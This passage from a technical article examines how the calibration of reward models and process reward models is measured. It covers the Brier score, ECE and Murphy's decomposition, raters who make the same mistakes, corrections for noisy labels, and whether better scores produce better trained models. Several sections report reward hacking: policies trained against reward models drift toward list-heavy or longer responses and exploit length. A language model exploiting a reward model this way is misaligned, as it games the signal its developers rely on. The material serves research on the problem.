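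They compared it with four other methods, including an ensemble of five networks, on simulated control tasks such as walking and steering through a maze. After a small initial set of labels, each method learned from 60 more, either choosing its own queries or receiving random ones. The labels were synthetic, sampled from Bradley–Terry probabilities based on the tasks' true rewards.

PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE but came second on the Brier score, behind the ensemble that chose its own queries. It is unclear how Zhou and Biyik computed ECE on their one-sided test set, so it is also unclear what this difference in ranking means.

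If confidence was compared with the share of correct picks, Murphy's decomposition applies. Assuming that PreferenceEKF's lower ECE also gave it a lower reliability term, the ensemble's better Brier score must have come from higher resolution. PreferenceEKF would then be better calibrated but worse at separating the pairs it ranks correctly from those it gets wrong.

If both metrics use the probability assigned to the preferred item, ECE is the average shortfall from 1, and the Brier score is the average squared shortfall. Suppose one model gives the preferred item 0.95 on four-fifths of the pairs and 0.20 on the rest, while another gives it 0.75 on every pair. The first has the lower ECE (0.20 against 0.25) but the higher Brier score (0.13 against 0.06), because squaring gives more weight to its confident mistakes. If so, the ensemble did better because it made fewer confident mistakes,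 and the ECE does not measure calibration.

The reversal is also weak evidence about the methods themselves. According to the chart's caption, it comes from three training runs on a single walking task, although the appendix describes results pooled over tasks. Zhou and Biyik's log loss results are stronger evidence because they cover 12 runs on each of 12 tasks. On that measure, PreferenceEKF matched or beat every other method. Its advantage may not extend to human preferences. When Zhou and Biyik repeated the experiment with crowd-sourced human labels, no method predicted the choices well, and none improved by choosing its own queries.

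### Scoring against the share of annotators

Some test sets record several people's choices for each pair, so a reward model can also be scored on how closely it matches the split in those choices. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train ensembles of reward models to reproduce this split. If 70% of annotators prefer the first response, members holding 70% of the ensemble's total weight should score it higher than the second.

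They measure the average squared difference between the ensemble's share and the annotators' share, and call it the Brier score in an appendix. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) uses the name similarly for models that score solution steps, with the observed success rate in place of the annotators' share. Both quantities differ from the score Brier proposed, which compares a forecast with a single outcome of 0 or 1.

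If a share p of the annotators prefers the first response and the forecast is f, scoring against the share gives (f − p)². Averaging the Brier score over the individual votes adds p(1 − p), which no forecaster can avoid, as shown earlier. When annotators split three to one for the first response, a forecast of 0.75 scores 0 against the share and 0.1875 against single votes, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.0625 and 0.25. The two forecasts' scores differ by 0.0625 either way, so both versions rank models identically on the same data.

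When forecasts are scored against vote shares, a constant forecast of 0.5 no longer has a fixed score of 0.25. Its score depends on how much the annotators disagree. On MultiPref, a dataset where the majority side averages 63% of the votes, that score must lie between 0.017 and 0.065. On a set of Reddit summaries where the majority averages 84%, it must lie between 0.116 and 0.17. A model that scored 0.08 would therefore be worse than the constant forecast on MultiPref but clearly better than it on the Reddit summaries.

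Halpern and colleagues' measure improves on ECE by comparing the forecast with the annotators on each pair separately, without first grouping pairs that have similar forecasts. With many annotators per pair, it equals the reliability term plus the grouping loss, so a constant forecast of 0.5 no longer gets a perfect result. The property they call "pairwise calibration" is therefore much stricter than calibration in the usual sense.

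With few annotators, the observed share is noisy. Halpern and colleagues prove that this noise adds a constant to the expected score. If q is the share in the whole population and n people vote on each pair, the constant is the average of q(1 − q)/n. With four votes per pair, it is a quarter of what it would be with one. An evaluator can estimate the constant as the average of p(1 − p)/(n − 1), where p is the observed share, and subtract it from the score, which would leave an estimate of the model's own error on a typical pair.

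Ensembles of up to eight reward models, built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, were tested on four datasets. The procedure trains each model after the first on the errors that remain, then readjusts the weights of all the members. On every dataset, ensembles of two to four members had a lower error than the best possible single reward model with all-or-nothing predictions, which always predicts the majority preference.

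That benchmark is easy to beat. If the majority's share on a pair is p, siding with the majority costs (1 − p)² and a constant forecast of 0.5 costs (p − 0.5)². The first minus the second is 0.75 − p. Averaging over each dataset gives:

| Dataset | Pairs | Average votes per pair | Average majority share | Error of majority voting minus error of a constant 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 9,413 | 4 | 63% | 0.12 |
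| HelpSteer2 | 21,000 | 3.5 | 74% | 0.01 |
| PersonalLLM | 263,256 | 10 (reward models, not people) | 76% | −0.01 |
| Reddit summaries | 3,217 | 7.56 | 84% | −0.09 |

On MultiPref, and probably on HelpSteer2, a constant forecast of 0.5 would beat the all-or-nothing baseline. An ensemble of two models that always vote in opposite directions would produce that same forecast. The result on the Reddit summaries is more impressive because a constant 0.5 would lose to the baseline there. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would be a fairer baseline on every dataset, since it can assign a probability of 0.75 to a pair on which annotators split three to one.

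### Recovering resolution from published figures

Publishing the full decomposition takes little extra work, and studies of language models' own forecasts already report all or part of it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) gives all three of Murphy's terms for a language model's forecasts on prediction markets. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) gives the resolution and calibration terms for language models' assessments of their own competence at a task. For reward models, readers have to work from other figures, and how much of the decomposition they can recover depends on which figures a study reports.

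The accuracy part of resolution is (a − 0.5)², where a is the model's accuracy. Accuracy and ECE together show roughly how confident a model is on average, but not how its confidence differs between pairs it gets right and pairs it gets wrong, so the RewardBench 2 results can't show which models are less confident when they are wrong.

Adding a Brier score makes a big difference. Reliability is an average of squared gaps, so it can't be smaller than the square of the average gap, which is ECE². Putting this into Murphy's formula and subtracting the accuracy part gives

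confidence resolution ≥ 0.25 + ECE² − Brier score − (a − 0.5)².

Model D from the earlier comparison has an accuracy of 70%, an ECE of 0.12 and a Brier score of 0.2023. The formula gives a lower bound of 0.0221, and the true value is 0.0225. The bound is looser when the gap between confidence and accuracy varies a lot from bin to bin. On a small test set, the ECE should first be corrected for chance.

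Selective accuracy gives another lower bound. If a model's accuracy is a overall and b on the more confident half of the pairs, its confidence resolution is at least (b − a)². For model D, this bound is (0.85 − 0.70)² = 0.0225, which equals its confidence resolution because the model has only two levels of confidence.

The four rates in *RewardUQ* similarly give a lower bound on the resolution of its uncertainty signal. If a share s of the picks is confident, the resolution is at least s(1 − s) times the squared difference in accuracy between confident and unconfident picks. *RewardUQ* publishes these rates as charts, so readers can only estimate them. It also plots calibration diagrams in which the shading of each bar shows how many pairs it contains. With the exact counts, readers could compute the reliability and resolution of the binned forecasts.

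## Checks against answers known to be correct

Most of the benchmark figures above compare a reward model's forecasts with choices made by people or AI systems. If an evaluator replaces those choices with answers known to be correct, the forecasts and their sharpness stay the same. But the share of correct picks changes at each level of confidence, so reliability, confidence resolution and outcome uncertainty can all change.

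### Raters who are fooled together

Suppose that for every pair, raters choose one of the responses 80% of the time, and a model gives that response a probability of 0.8. The response they favor is the better one in 90% of pairs. In the other 10% it is worse, perhaps because it states a falsehood fluently.

| Measure | Against rater labels | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome uncertainty for "the pick is right" | 0.16 | 0.09 |
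| Reliability | 0 | 0.01 |
| Confidence resolution | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.10 |

The model is calibrated to the raters but underconfident about the truth. Its Brier score is still better against the truth than against the raters' choices, because its picks are right more often than raters choose them. Switching from the raters' choices to the truth changes the expected score by −(t − r)(2c − 1), where c is the model's confidence in its pick, r is the rate at which raters choose that pick, and t is the rate at which it is truly better. With c = r = 0.8 and t = 0.9, the change is −0.1 × 0.6 = −0.06.

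On the fooled tenth, the Brier score against the truth is 0.8² = 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 of a constant 0.5. The rater data can't identify those pairs, because the model's confidence is the same on them as elsewhere and extra raters would split four to one on them, as they do on the other pairs. Recalibrating to the truth would raise every confidence to 0.9, which improves the overall score to 0.09 but worsens the score on the fooled tenth to 0.81. So neither calibration to raters nor a good average score reveals errors that the raters share.

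A model whose confidence varies can do even worse. Suppose its confidence is 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.7 on the rest, and raters prefer the answers it picks at exactly those rates. The 0.9 half contains polished answers, on which raters mostly agree but more often make the same mistake than they do on the other half.

| Measure | Against rater labels | Against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Picks right at confidence 0.9 | 90% | 80% |
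| Picks right at confidence 0.7 | 70% | 90% |
| Outcome uncertainty for "the pick is right" | 0.16 | 0.1275 |
| Reliability | 0 | 0.025 |
| Confidence resolution | 0.01 | 0.0025 |
| Brier score | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| AUROC for error detection | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The Brier score is identical in both columns, but the more confident picks are wrong more often when judged against the truth. Of 1,000 picks, 150 are truly wrong. If a developer sends the 500 least confident picks to experts, the experts will find 50 of those errors, while 500 picks chosen at random would contain about 75.

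### Correcting scores for mistaken labels

Weather forecasters have a similar problem when their observations contain errors. *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error* (Ferro, 2017) explains that proper scoring rules then reward good forecasts of the observations rather than of the truth. A change in the quality of the observations can also hide a real change in the quality of the forecasts. In the same way, if a developer hires more careful raters between two versions of a reward model, the change in raters could hide a real change in the model.

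Ferro's remedy is a class of corrected scores that estimate, without bias, what the score would have been against the truth. For labels that flip at a known rate ε, one such score is

[(1 − ε) S(y) − ε S(1 − y)] / (1 − 2ε),

where S(y) is the ordinary score for the recorded label and S(1 − y) is the score for the opposite one.

A developer could estimate ε by asking experts to relabel a sample of pairs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a similar method for AI judges, based on a set of responses that both people and the AI have labelled. The method treats the human labels as correct, so it can't detect errors in them.

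The correction fails when the model shares the raters' mistakes. In the first example, raters are wrong on 20% of ordinary pairs and 80% of fooled ones, or 26% overall. With ε = 0.26, the corrected Brier score is −0.035, an impossible value that implies the model is right on 112.5% of pairs. The formula assumes that raters err equally often whether the model's pick is right or wrong, but here they err four times as often when the pick is wrong.

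A safer method is to relabel a random sample with correct answers, score it against both the raters' labels and the correct ones, and add the average difference (correct minus rater) to the rater-based score on the full test set. This works whatever the pattern of the raters' mistakes. In the example, the average difference is −0.06, which brings the rater-based score of 0.16 to the correct 0.10.

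### Measuring the chance that a solution succeeds

In mathematics, evaluators can measure what a process reward model should predict without asking raters. It should predict the solver's chance of reaching the correct answer from an unfinished solution. To estimate that chance, Park and colleagues had a language model write eight solutions to each question. They cut each solution off after every step and had the same model finish each partial solution eight times. If six of the eight completions were correct, the estimated chance was 0.75.

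Their Brier score compares forecasts with this success rate, much as the earlier score used annotators' shares. Estimating the rate from only eight completions adds noise of at most 0.25/8, or about 0.03, to the score.

The main process reward model they tested was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. Six language models from 2024 or early 2025, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The questions came from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is harder.

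Park and colleagues then fine-tuned the process reward model on success rates for 500 other problems from the MATH dataset. They call this calibration, but it does more than the recalibration discussed so far, because the fine-tuned model scores each partial solution from its text. Two partial solutions with the same original score can therefore get different new scores, so fine-tuning can improve resolution as well as reliability.

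| Problems | Model writing the solutions | Brier before | Brier after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.241 | 0.069 | 0.279 | 0.094 |
| MATH500 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.148 | 0.083 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| MATH500 | Average of all six | 0.168 | 0.095 | 0.168 | 0.108 |
| AIME | Llama 3.2 (1 billion) | 0.194 | 0.003 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.414 | 0.069 | 0.508 | 0.069 |
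| AIME | Average of all six | 0.307 | 0.056 | 0.377 | 0.069 |

Before fine-tuning, the scores were mostly too high, and the average ECE was more than twice as large on AIME as on MATH500. On MATH500, the scores were furthest off for the weakest language model. On AIME, the order roughly reversed, and the scores were furthest off for the two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. This may be because a stronger model's failed solutions look more convincing.

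The very low errors after fine-tuning on AIME need to be compared with a baseline. The smallest Llama model solves fewer than 1 in 200 of these problems, so a constant forecast of 0 would also have a Brier score of about 0.004 or less. Measuring the resolution of the fine-tuned scores would also require the variance of the success rates, which serves as the outcome uncertainty here.

### Why fixed adjustments failed on harder problems

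Park and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, isotonic regression and histogram binning. These often helped with weak language models, whose chances of success the process reward model overestimated fairly consistently, but they generally did badly on AIME. Each method applies a fixed function to the score, so it can't be right for both datasets if a score of 0.9 means a 75% chance of success on MATH500 but 20% on AIME. A fine-tuned model can use the content of the problem to tell the two cases apart.

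Part of the remaining error may come from using the median as the forecast. The fine-tuned model predicts the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate, and Park and colleagues scored the 50th. Suppose that 60% of a group of similar-looking partial solutions never succeed and the other 40% always do. The median success rate is 0, but the correct probability for the group is the mean, 0.4. Forecasting the median would give a Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the mean.

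This also complicates a comparison in *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026). Their method learns the whole distribution of possible success rates, so a developer can choose any percentile afterwards. With the same process reward model and source of calibration data, they report an average Brier score on AIME of 0.58 before adjustment, 0.30 with their own version of the older percentile-prediction method, and 0.20 with the new method. But they scored the new method on its mean and the older one on its median, which may account for some of the gap between the two.

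Their starting errors are also much larger than Park and colleagues' 0.31, and their version of the older method does far worse than the original's 0.056. Their version trained only a new output layer, whereas Park and colleagues also adjusted the language model underneath. In both studies, the original scores are too high and get worse on harder problems, but the size of the error is uncertain.

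Miscalibration matters when a developer uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. That is 44 attempts at p = 0.1, 7 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 0.99. With the original scores, this rule led to barely more than one attempt per MATH500 question, and the smallest Llama model got 23% right, the same as with a single attempt. With cautious forecasts from the fine-tuned model, the rule led to about 41 attempts on average and 46% right, close to the 48% from always making 64 attempts.

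Well-calibrated reward models did not always select correct solutions. Park and colleagues describe another process reward model, ReasonEval, as fairly well calibrated from the start. But when it was used to pick the best of 64 solutions by the distilled Qwen model on MATH500, only 63% of its choices were correct, compared with 76% for a single attempt. The poorly calibrated Qwen process reward model reached 86%. Ma and colleagues likewise warn that their adjustment can't produce useful uncertainty estimates from a model that ranks solutions badly.

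### Counting overestimates separately

Park and colleagues also report a "positive Brier score", which counts only forecasts that are too high. If f is the forecast and p the measured success rate, it is the average of

max(f − p, 0)².

Before fine-tuning, overestimates made up 83% of the average Brier score on MATH500 and 97% on AIME. Separating overestimates from underestimates is useful because an overestimate can make a developer stop generating solutions too early, while an underestimate wastes computing time.

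The positive Brier score is not proper, because a forecaster who always says 0 never overestimates and so gets a perfect score. The measure makes sense only alongside the full Brier score.

*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, from October 2026, uses this measure on problems that combine text and images. It splits the error in a score into two parts:

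score − p₂ = (score − p₁) + (p₁ − p₂),

where p₁ is the chance of success for the language model that supplied the training labels and p₂ is the chance for the model now solving the problem. If the score is 0.8, p₁ is 0.7 and p₂ is 0.3, most of the overestimate of 0.5 comes from the switch to a weaker solver.

The paper's method, BayesianPRM, trains an ensemble of 20 small networks on one language model. Another network learns how much weight to give each member on each partial solution, and the method then shifts weight towards members with lower scores. This shift is small when members nearly agree and large when they don't. With the paper's settings, two members that start with equal weight and score 0.90 and 0.85 combine to about 0.86, while scores of 0.9 and 0.5 combine to almost exactly 0.5.

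BayesianPRM lowered the average Brier score from 0.209 to 0.173 and the positive Brier score from 0.195 to 0.148 on four benchmarks, with 1,000 partial solutions from each and 16 completions per partial solution. The difference between the two scores is the contribution of underestimates, which rose from 0.015 to 0.026. With a different solver, Qwen3-VL-8B, it rose from 0.027 to 0.056. The method therefore reduces total error partly by producing more forecasts that are too low.

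A second comparison supports the idea that the solver matters. When the held-out labels came from the same model that later solved the test problems, BayesianPRM's Brier score fell further, to 0.123. Fixed adjustments still did poorly with these labels, with isotonic regression scoring 0.237 and temperature scaling 0.260. Park and colleagues' method scored 0.167.

*Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) focuses on the first part of the error, which comes from the model's incomplete knowledge. Its model predicts a success probability and a second number for how firmly the evidence supports it. A forecast of 0.5 can mean that about half of all completions will succeed, or that the model has too little evidence to predict whether most will succeed or most will fail. One completion isn't enough to distinguish these cases, but 16 are. In the October 2026 tests, though, this model's probabilities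 had a slightly worse average Brier score (0.225) than those of an ordinary process reward model (0.209).

### Expert and verified labels

Comparisons of finished responses need a different check. The most direct would be to score the same confidences on the same pairs twice, once against ordinary raters' labels and once against experts' labels. Published studies cover parts of this comparison.

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 language models as judges on JudgeBench, where each pair contains one objectively correct response and one incorrect one. Using metrics including ECE, the Brier score and log loss, it found overconfidence, meaning that the judges' confidence can exceed their accuracy against verified answers. Without rater labels for the same pairs, the results don't show whether the judges make the same mistakes as people.

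*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a closer parallel to the fooled raters. AI judges decided whether to endorse another model's answer, and the researchers compared their verdicts with known solutions. In 14 of 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70% of the judges' errors were endorsements of wrong answers. Judges given arguments from only one side tended to accept a plausible account. Some strong judges given no arguments made more of the opposite mistake, solving the problem incorrectly themselves and then rejecting a correct answer. Endorsing wrong answers is the more serious error for training because it rewards wrong solutions. These errors are also not random, which violates the assumption behind simple corrections for flipped labels.

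Expert labels are expensive. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), specialists earned $250 an hour to judge long answers in mathematics and 30 academic subjects. At that rate, having three experts each spend ten minutes per pair on 500 pairs would cost $62,500. Experts also disagree, so the organisers told them to focus on major errors and omissions and used majority votes for some labels.

Developers can verify labels more cheaply with AI, but the AI systems may share mistakes. For the factual questions in *RewardBench 2* (2025), GPT-4o classified responses as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then chose the most accurate response in each set of four, and the developers discarded the roughly 30% of items on which the two systems disagreed. This removes many labelling errors, but it probably removes difficult questions too, and it keeps any item on which both systems make the same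 mistake.

Some of the inaccurate responses came from models instructed to make subtle errors, and others contained errors that arose naturally. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural errors, so a test built on planted errors may overstate how well a reward model spots falsehoods in use.

Even the answers and tests used for checking can be flawed. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points to incorrect reference answers in a database-query benchmark and inadequate tests in SWE-Bench, a set of programming tasks. *SCAN* (2025) found that the success rate of repeated completions overstates how likely a step is to be correct, because a capable model often notices an earlier mistake and recovers. A success rate of 0.75 fairly estimates the chance of finishing correctly, but it doesn't mean that the step is probably right.

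### Questions without checkable answers

Park and colleagues and Ma and colleagues tested only mathematics, and both leave other subjects for later work. Fixed adjustments probably fail on other subjects too, because they fail whenever the same score means different things on different prompts. The size of the overestimates is less likely to carry over, because some of it comes from switching to a weaker solver, and a reward model that compares two finished responses doesn't have to predict what a solver will do next.

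Sampling more completions brings the measured success rate closer to the true one, whereas adding raters only measures more precisely what such raters think, including the mistakes they share.

Many questions have no correct answer to check. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024) sorts the reasons annotators disagree into ten categories. Most disagreements came from causes such as unclear requests and different tastes in style, not random error. If half the raters want a short answer and half a long one, an expert label would not improve on a forecast of 0.5.

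*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) distinguishes questions of fact, where calibrated confidence helps to flag likely errors, from questions of preference, where it preserves legitimate differences of opinion. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of question a pair contains before treating low confidence as a sign of error.

Many responses contain both factual claims that experts can check and qualities that are a matter of taste. In an answer about a medicine, a pharmacist can check the dose, but whether the tone is reassuring depends on the reader. Developers could have experts check the factual claims in a random sample of such answers, then test whether the reward model is less confident on the pairs where ordinary raters chose the answer with the wrong dose. If it is, that would be evidence about the model's confidence on claims of that kind, but not on tone or on claims the experts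 can't settle.

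## Whether better scores lead to better trained models

A reward model with a better log loss or Brier score helps only if the method for selecting responses or training the language model uses whatever improved.

### When calibration can matter

In best-of-n selection, a developer generates n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so temperature scaling, or any other adjustment that preserves the order, doesn't change which response is kept. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) proves this for a method that adjusts a reward model's scale separately for each rater. On PRISM, a dataset of ratings from about 1,400 people, separate adjustments lowered log loss by 5.7% compared with one shared adjustment, but accuracy was 68.34% either way.

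Reinforcement learning can also depend on the size of the scores. *Helping or Herding?* sets out the usual objective, which is the average score minus λ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and its starting point. This penalty discourages the model from drifting too far. The ideal solution multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

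Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability, their scores differ by 1.1, and λ is 1. The trained model then gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 0.75. Doubling the scores raises this to 0.90, and doubling λ as well brings it back to 0.75. Developers tune λ anyway, so overconfidence that is the same on every prompt may do little harm. But if a reward model is overconfident about medicine and not about code, no single value of λ corrects this.

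Some popular training methods are unaffected by the overall scale of the reward model's scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts their average score and usually divides by their standard deviation, which cancels the effect of doubling every score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only which response in each pair is preferred, so when a reward model labels the pairs, only the order of its scores matters.

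Confidence resolution can also matter when the size of the scores affects training. Models A and B from the earlier comparison both pick correctly on 70% of pairs, but only B is less confident when it is wrong. Keeping the higher-scoring of two responses works equally well with either model. But if a developer trains with λ = 1, starting from equal probabilities, the trained model gives the response that raters prefer 58% of the time with A and 62.5% with B, because B shifts the probabilities most on the pairs where it is most often right. Training with B also moves the trained model further from its starting point, but even if a smaller λ lets A move it equally far, A still reaches only 60%.

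Subtracting an uncertainty estimate from each score can change how responses rank, so it can also affect best-of-n selection. The subtraction helps only if the estimate tends to be higher for responses that the reward model overrates.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of which measures predict training results. Its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 human preference pairs and a set of questions with checkable answers. The researchers trained nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, each with a different reward model. Each reward model scored the same 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. For each prompt, the response it scored highest became the preferred one in a training pair, and a response of randomly chosen rank became the rejected one.

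Each copy was trained on its pairs with DPO and then put on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from unnamed models. Visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days in September 2024. Without DPO training, the model had an Arena score of 1178.

| Reward model | Arena score after training | Accuracy on human preferences | "Brier score" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 66.6% | 0.07 |
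| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 64.6% | 0.10 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 | 62.1% | 0.20 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 | 59.1% | 0.20 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 60.6% | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 62.4% | 0.11 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 56.6% | 0.07 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 | 61.0% | 0.20 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 | 59.3% | 0.14 |

The gap between the top and bottom copies corresponds to the top one winning about 56% of votes. Four copies scored slightly below the untrained model, but the differences were within the margin of error.

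Accuracy on the human preference pairs predicted the results best, with a correlation of 0.71 to the Arena scores in the table. Frick and colleagues got a correlation of up to 0.80 when they graded each reward model mainly on its weakest categories of prompt. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the results.

The "Brier score", which has a correlation of −0.06, measures how well a reward model ranks the 20 language models that wrote the responses in the human preference pairs. It penalises confident mistakes about which of two language models people prefer overall. It does not assess preference probabilities for individual pairs, and errors on those pairs can cancel out in the ranking. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B has the lowest accuracy in the table but ties for the best "Brier score", and the copy trained with it came near the bottom.

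The experiment could not have detected an effect of calibration, because the training pairs depended only on the order of the scores. Temperature scaling preserves that order, so it would have left all nine datasets unchanged. The results are evidence about accuracy, and so about the part of resolution that reflects accuracy, but not about reliability.

The sample of nine models is also small. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 to 0.9 for the correlation of 0.71, and about −0.7 to 0.6 for the correlation of −0.06. Frick and colleagues point out that they tested one base model and one offline training method. Offline training uses responses collected in advance, so the language model had little chance to learn to produce new kinds of response that the reward model overrates.

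### Benchmark accuracy in later studies

*RewardBench 2* tests selection and training separately. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with results from best-of-16 selection on seven sets of tasks. The training experiments used 17 reward models and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an online method that trains on fresh responses. Very poor reward models gave worse results, but those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark did about equally well. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different origins, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score.

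Two reward models with similar accuracy can also have opposite effects. *R-Align* (2026) used Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had comparable benchmark results, to train the same 8-billion-parameter model. Rewards rose steadily in both runs, but on outside tests the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a reward model's RewardBench score mattered less than its vulnerability to exploits such as lengthening responses. Training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise scores this way, whereas response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

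The choice of test questions also affects how well scores predict training results. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with 17 reward models. Accuracy on an existing multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained more than 60%. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that ordinary accuracy counts all wrong rankings equally, although some are harmless or even useful in training. Weighting errors by their likely harm usually improved the correlation with training results, but the correlation could still be weak.

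### Reward models that diverge in use

In 2023, *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models with nearly identical accuracy can behave very differently in use. The study used five versions of a language model that differed only in their pretraining seed, with five reward models fine-tuned from each. At the largest model size, the 25 reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

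Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses out of 16 more than half the time. Some of these differences are harmless, because several of the 16 may be almost equally good. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the top response much lower than the model that ranked it first. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the trained model's responses grew less and less alike, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

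Averaging several reward models improved best-of-n selection on the summaries. Outputs chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an average of five reward models that shared a pretraining run and 90% for an average of five that did not. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the smaller models' errors. Penalising disagreement between the models added little, since the plain average usually performed best or close to it.

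Ensembles also failed when all their members made the same mistake. About 8% of the responses in the helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble, roughly 50% of the model's responses were lists. On the summarization task, training doubled the length of the model's summaries.

### Why scores on the original pairs may not carry over

Selecting for high scores also selects for overestimates. Suppose each score is the sum of a response's true quality and an independent error, where quality and error are both normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The best-scoring of 16 responses then has an average score of 2.5 but an average quality of 1.25, even though the errors average zero over all responses. Halving every score would make each one equal the response's expected quality, but the same response would still be chosen. To get better responses, the developer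 needs a more discriminating reward model. With an error variance of 0.5, the average quality of the chosen response rises to 1.44.

Recalibrating a reward model on the original pairs is not enough if training changes the kinds of response the language model produces. Suppose the reward model has a confidence of 0.8 on a large group of pairs. In a tenth of them, it favours a response because it is a list, and it is right half the time. In the rest, it is right five times in six. It is therefore right on 80% of the pairs overall, which matches its confidence. If training raises the share of pairs where it favours a response for being a list to half, it will be right on only 67% at the same confidence. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of pair counted as grouping loss on the original test set, but part of it becomes miscalibration under the new mix.

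One remedy is to collect new outcomes during training. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) trains a model on predicted rewards for AI research and checks some of those predictions against real runs. When the predictor stayed fixed, predicted rewards exceeded real ones by about 2.0 after 96 steps. With repeated recalibration on real outcomes, the gap stayed below 1 and fell to 0.17 by step 128.

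### Training with a better-calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) come closer to a direct test of calibration in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mathematics problems, using AI judges that estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Two of the judges were built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. One took its probability from the model's ordinary next-word predictions, while the other, a product of the researchers' own company, had an extra output layer trained to make decisions. They used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the rewards affected training.

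| Reward | ECE during training | Brier score during training | Accuracy on MATH500 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision judge | 0.074 | 0.077 | 76.8% |
| Next-word judge | 0.141 | 0.106 | 75.5% |
| Known correct answers | – | – | 76.9% |
| Random | – | – | 72.8% |

The model scored 72.2% before training, so training with either judge clearly helped. The two trained models' scores differed by 1.3 points, but this may be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.5 to 3.1 points and each judge was used in only one training run. The decision judge was also slightly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, so even a clear difference could not have been attributed to calibration alone. In 57% of the groups of eight answers, all were right or all were wrong, so better ranking could not help there.

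The decision judge's calibration did not hold on harder problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated it on problems of mixed difficulty. When they trained only on problems the starting model mostly failed, the judge gave answers an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. The model trained with the judge and partial credit for correct steps scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for training on known answers. That difference was not statistically significant either.

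### Giving uncertain scores less weight

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes UARM, a method that reduces the influence of uncertain scores. Its reward model predicts numerical ratings instead of preferences between pairs. For each response, the model estimates quantiles of the possible rating and uses the median as the score. It then finds the narrowest interval that spans a fixed number of adjacent quantiles. The researchers set that number so that the intervals contain the true rating for 90% of held-out responses. A wide interval means the score is uncertain.

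The test of UARM measured the mean squared error of its predictions on the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals. The table compares this error with that of an ordinary reward model on a random half, and with those of other methods, each on the half where its uncertainty was lowest.

| Dataset | Random half | Deep ensemble | Best competing method | UARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.611 | 0.433 | 0.396 | 0.387 |
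| UltraFeedback | 1.481 | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.383 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.173 | 0.110 | 0.042 | 0.013 |

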